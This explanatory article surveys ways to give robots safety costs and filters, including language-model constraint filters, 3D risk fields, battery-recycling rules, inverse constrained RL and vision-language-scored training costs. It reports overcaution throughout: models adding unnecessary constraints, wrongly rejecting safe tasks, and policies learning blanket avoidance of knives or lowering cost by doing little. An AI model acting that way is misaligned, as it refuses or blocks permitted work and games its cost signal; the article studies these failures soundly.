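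For an open container of liquid, the cost could depend on the tilt and on what lies beneath:

$$c_{\text{liquid}} = w\,\Big(0.1+\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\phi-\phi_0}{90}\Big)\Big)$$

The tilt φ is in degrees, and φ₀ is the tilt at which the liquid starts to spill. The weight w is 0 above a cup or a sink and 1 above a laptop or a power strip. Pouring water into a cup has a cost of 0 at any tilt. Tipping the container 45 degrees past the spilling point above a power strip has a cost of 0.6. Carrying it level above the strip has a cost of 0.1 because someone could bump the arm. Carrying an empty mug over a laptop also has a cost of 0.1, although nothing can spill. Pouring into a cup that is already full has a cost of 0, even if the water overflows onto the laptop beside it.

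A badly chosen threshold can make a cost like these almost a ban on the object. If the 0.3 m in the knife formula were 5 m, a robot in an ordinary kitchen would incur a cost whenever the blade pointed even slightly toward anyone in the room.

### Language models that name the dangerous relations

Writing a formula for every pair of household objects would take far too long. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model to identify the dangerous relations. Their semantic safety filter changes commands sent to a robot arm, whether they come from a person or a program, if they would create one of those relations.

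The system first builds a 3D map of the scene from camera images and labels each object. It then queries GPT-4o about the held object and each object in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output specifies that the cup must not be above the laptop, that the arm should move cautiously near the laptop, and that the gripper should not rotate freely. If the gripper holds a dry sponge instead, the arm may pass over the laptop.

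A control barrier function enforces the ban on moving above the laptop. The system computes a number h that is positive outside the forbidden region, zero at its edge and negative inside. It then limits how fast h can fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and a quarter of that when the arm had to move cautiously. At h = 0.4, h can therefore fall by at most 0.16 per second, or 0.04 with caution. This limit shrinks to zero as h does, so the cup slows down as it nears the edge of the region and stops there. The filter runs 45 times a second, each time choosing the movement that is closest to the command while satisfying this limit and similar ones for collisions.

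Brunke and colleagues tested it with people steering the arm by remote control. The table gives the average share of time steps that broke a constraint:

| Object in the gripper | Nearby objects | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop, books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons, paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
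| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The zeros show that the arm stayed within the language model's constraints, but not that those constraints were correct. Brunke and colleagues checked the constraints by comparing GPT-4o's answers with a list of more than 50 correct ones. GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints, but 40% of the constraints it gave were not on the list and were therefore unnecessary, even though the researchers had adjusted the prompt using a dataset of this kind.

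A needless constraint could keep a knife away from a paper towel, and the study doesn't report how often such constraints interfered with a task. In a small user study, the filter did not slow people down. They moved bottles 132 times an hour with it and 120 without it, and the filter cut violations from 5% of the time to none.

### Risk fields built from the camera image

The semantic filter's language model receives only a list of object names and a short description of the scene. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, from November 2026, uses a vision-language model that also receives the picture and the instruction. This model either rejects the task or picks from a short list of relations to avoid, such as "above", "below" or "inside", and names the two objects involved.

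The system then finds both objects in the image and locates them in space using depth measurements. For a cup and a laptop, it extends the laptop's shape upward into a pillar and smooths the pillar into a risk field, which marks how close any point is to the dangerous region. It checks the corners and faces of a box around the cup, not just the cup's center, so the handle can't enter the region either. A steering rule bends the arm's path around the region.

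In simulation, the researchers compared this with ordinary collision avoidance. These averages combine three tasks with an avoidable hazard and three safe versions:

| Method | Hazardous tasks completed safely | Share of path inside a hazard region | Safe versions completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision avoidance | 3% | 15.2% | 100% |
| Risk fields | 66% | 4.4% | 97% |

The risk fields reduced success on only one of the safe tasks, moving a raw steak to a cutting board, where it fell from 100% to 91%. The safe tasks would have shown if the robot avoided steaks or drawers, but not if it avoided cups, because one of them replaces the cup of coffee with a cube.

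Needless rejections depended heavily on how GPT-4o received the question:

| Input and form of answer | Tasks with avoidable hazards rejected | Safe tasks rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction, written prompt | 63 of 93 | 42 of 90 |
| Instruction and image, written prompt | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Instruction and text description, menu | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Instruction and image, menu | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

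All four versions rejected all 96 tasks that really were too dangerous. The menu may have helped because it lists ways to make a task safe, so the model doesn't have to choose between ignoring a hazard and refusing. The menu seems to matter less for newer models. In a separate comparison, GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly rejected no tasks with a written prompt alone, while GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 80%.

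### When an exact rule makes little difference

A rule that describes the danger exactly should interfere less than one that keeps the robot away from an object altogether. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, tested this in simulation. A metal object can short-circuit a battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but being near one terminal is harmless. With d₁ and d₂ as the distances to the terminals and ρ as a safety margin, the two rules block an action when

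$$\text{exact rule: } d_1 \le \rho \text{ and } d_2 \le \rho \qquad\quad \text{keep-out rule: } d_1 \le \rho \text{ or } d_2 \le \rho$$

At the same 20 mm margin, the exact rule would have blocked 0.2% of an unfiltered policy's actions, and the keep-out rule 10.9%. But the keep-out rule doesn't need such a wide margin, because a robot heading for both terminals usually reaches one of them first. At 10 mm, it prevented as many hazards as the exact rule did at 20 mm and let the robot complete about as many tasks.

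What the filter did after blocking an action mattered much more:

| Rule | Response to a blocked action | Tasks completed | Episodes with a hazard | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | | 44.8% | 26.9% | |
| Keep-out, 10 mm | Back away | 44.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Exact, 20 mm | Back away | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Exact, 20 mm | Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Exact, 20 mm | Smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |

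A robot that held still stayed near the terminals, where the filter kept blocking it. Someone watching it freeze beside the battery might conclude that it avoided batteries, even though the rule was exact. The smallest correction had the opposite problem because it kept the object close to the edge of the forbidden region. Brunke and colleagues' filter also computes the smallest correction, but with different geometry and hazards.

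Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other carried objects. The keep-out rule cut the share of hazardous episodes from 18–30% to at most 0.5%, and task success rose for two of the three objects. The rule blocked 2.3% to 2.5% of actions, but this includes blocks that prevented a short circuit, so it doesn't measure how often the rule intervened needlessly.

The battery was only an obstacle, like the pitchfork in SafeVLA's example, so the results don't support using a keep-out rule for knives, which a robot has to touch to put away. If the task had been to attach a probe to one of the battery's terminals, the keep-out rule would have blocked it at any margin, while the exact rule would have allowed it.

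### From a filter to a training cost

These three filters act at run time and leave the policy unchanged. None of the three studies used the same relations as training costs. In simulation, a designer could add a cost of 1 for every step in which the cup is above the laptop (whenever h is negative). The policy would then learn to go around the laptop by itself, provided that training also included safe uses of the cup.

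Mistakes would also be harder to undo, since a designer can delete a needless constraint from a filter but would have to retrain a policy to remove one.

*SafeDojo* (2026) shows how a learned cost can depend on what the robot is about to do. A network takes a representation of the current scene and the robot's next eight movements, and predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. These predictions then serve as the cost when a VLA trains inside a simulated video of the future. On one set of tasks with obstacles, the share of episodes completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The cost covers only contact with obstacles, but a network of this design could give the same knife a low cost when the planned movement leads to the drawer and a high cost when it leads to a hand.

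### Learning the rule from people who follow it

People handle knives safely without writing down their rules, and a robot might infer those rules by watching them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker route to a goal, but there is a lion on it, so an expert takes the upper one. The learner knows the reward, so it can infer from the detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

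The method alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints and updating those constraints by comparing the policy with the expert. Each update makes actions that only the policy takes more likely to count as forbidden, and actions that the expert takes more likely to count as allowed.

For a robot that handles knives, everything depends on what the expert was filmed doing. Suppose four chores are equally rewarding: putting away a spoon, a glass, a knife with nobody near, or a knife right next to a child. Ten demonstrations include only spoons and glasses. The method assumes that the expert chooses evenly among equally rewarding actions that are allowed, which gives:

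| Possible constraint | Chores allowed | Probability of the ten demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | (1/4)¹⁰ |
| No knives next to children | 3 | (1/3)¹⁰ |
| No knives | 2 | (1/2)¹⁰ |

The demonstrations are about 58 times as probable under the complete ban as under the narrower rule, and each further demonstration without a knife multiplies that ratio by 1.5. But if the expert puts away a knife even once with nobody near, the demonstrations have zero probability under the ban, and the narrower rule fits best. Similarly, a single careless demonstration with a knife next to a child would rule out the narrower rule.

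Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that favors the smallest set of constraints that can explain the expert's behavior. The penalty discourages a ban on knives, but in the example it would have to outweigh that factor of 58.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same tendency with a learner looking for the shortest path across a grid. Whenever its path crosses an area that the expert never visited, it marks that area as forbidden. The survey also notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why these methods usually take the reward as known. If a robot's designers assumed that the expert wanted to tidy everything, but the expert had left the knife out to cut bread, the robot could wrongly infer that putting the knife away is forbidden.

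AutoRT's recordings would be a poor source for this method because its rules kept sharp objects out of them. Good demonstrations would include people putting knives away, slicing food and handing knives over by the handle, with other people at various distances. The method could then infer how distance from people matters. The survey's example is merging onto a highway, where a driver's safe distance from other cars depends on speed, traffic and weather.

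### Costs scored by a vision-language model

A vision-language model could also judge each moment of training directly, without a formula or an expert. Tayal and Nambi proposed ShieldVLA, which does this with a set of rubrics, as an alternative to SafeVLA's constant penalty. For tests in SafeVLA's simulated homes, Qwen3-VL-8B scores each camera frame from 0 to 1 on five hazards. The system takes a weighted sum of these scores and adjusts it using a record of whether anything unsafe happened in the episode.

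The rubrics follow SafeVLA's five conditions, including dangerous equipment. The danger rubric, weighted 5 out of 19, gives 1.0 for "Direct contact with a highly dangerous object" and lists sharp items among its examples. A robot carefully carrying a knife to a drawer could therefore score the full 5 points. Being near a dangerous object without touching it scores 0.3, or a weighted 1.5 points, so this cost can apply even where SafeVLA's would not. Although a sophisticated model produces the score, the cost as written is a category-level one.

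ShieldVLA uses the scores differently from SafeVLA. A critic learns from them to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If so, the policy trains only to earn reward, and if not, it trains only to get back to safety:

$$\mathcal{L} = g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-g)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$$

Here g is 1 when the critic's estimate is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight β rises and falls like a Lagrange multiplier, but it has no effect at moments classified as safe (g = 0).

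In simulation, ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA on all five tests. Success here means reaching the goal without a single violation, so SafeVLA's rates are lower than those its own researchers reported:

| Test | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding an object in a house | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
| Driving a small wheeled robot | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
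| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |
| Steering a simple simulated car | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |

The success rate rose by an average of 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the mean of the five reductions in the table is about 48%. In at least one test, much of the gain came from separating reward from recovery. When the researchers kept the same critic for the wheeled robot but used it as a constant penalty, the success rate was 33% instead of 54%.

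The separation should reduce general caution, because a robot in an empty hallway trains as if there were no safety cost. But it could make category avoidance worse. If the critic learned to treat any knife in the gripper as unsafe, a policy holding a knife would train only to stop holding it and would get no reward signal for finishing the chore. Under SafeVLA's method, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. ShieldVLA's tests don't break down success by object, so they can't show whether category avoidance gets worse.

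The scores were weak. In the house navigation test, a frame from an unsafe episode scored as more dangerous than a frame from a safe one only 54.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This may be partly because most frames in an unsafe episode show nothing dangerous. The policy still improved with this score, so it is unclear what the score was measuring.

### A score that followed the scene

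In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming examined a simpler score based on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. The score compared each frame of a simulated car race with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. They applied it to recordings of policies that had never trained on it, so the score could not have influenced the driving.

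The score began to fall about 20 steps before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that it mostly measured whether the picture still looked like the scene in the captions. The picture stops matching once the car begins to veer off course, whether or not there is a barrier ahead. The drop averaged 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, and only 0.34 when it was close. Rewriting the four safe captions as negatives made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.95 between the old and new scores. A score built only from what all eight captions had in common, a race car on a track, kept 73% of the drop.

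They also trained new policies in a driving simulator, using the score to adjust a reward bonus. Without the vision-language model, 28.1% of episodes were catastrophic, compared with 19.2% with it. Replacing the changing score with a constant reduced the rate to 17.6%, so the lower rate with the model is not evidence that the score detects hazards.

A policy can also lower its cost by doing less. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, found that CLIP-based training cut catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest driving setting. However, 28.6% of the CLIP-trained policies' episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for ordinary safety training. In the easiest setting, catastrophic episodes became more common.

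These results apply to CLIP and a few driving and navigation simulators. ShieldVLA uses a different type of model and prompts it with specific questions about each hazard, which may work better.

### When a score would teach a robot to avoid knives

A vision-language score would reproduce category avoidance if it rated every picture of a knife as dangerous. ShieldVLA's danger rubric makes this more likely by naming sharp items. Captions could unintentionally have the same effect. If the dangerous captions mention a knife near a hand and the safe ones describe a tidy kitchen, any picture containing a knife may match the dangerous captions better.

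Mentioning the knife in both groups of captions should help, because subtracting one group's score from the other cancels what the captions share. This may not be enough, since the racing captions shared a car and a track and the score still varied with the scene. A model that barely responds to negation might also treat "a knife near a hand" and "a knife with no hand near it" as nearly the same.

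A model that interpreted the captions correctly could still fail if, like HazardArena's image-only judge, it couldn't identify what the robot was about to do. Scoring the planned movement as well, as *SafeDojo* does for collisions, would avoid this problem.

Designers could check a score before training any policy on it. They would need pictures of a knife and a spoon, each with and without a hand in the way, from the robot's own camera. With invented danger scores, the results might be:

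| Picture | Score that follows the object | Score that follows the danger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Knife, hand in the way | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Knife, nobody near | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Spoon, hand in the way | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Spoon, nobody near | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As with training episodes, the two scores differ when nobody is near the knife. A policy trained on the first score would incur nearly the full cost for putting that knife away.
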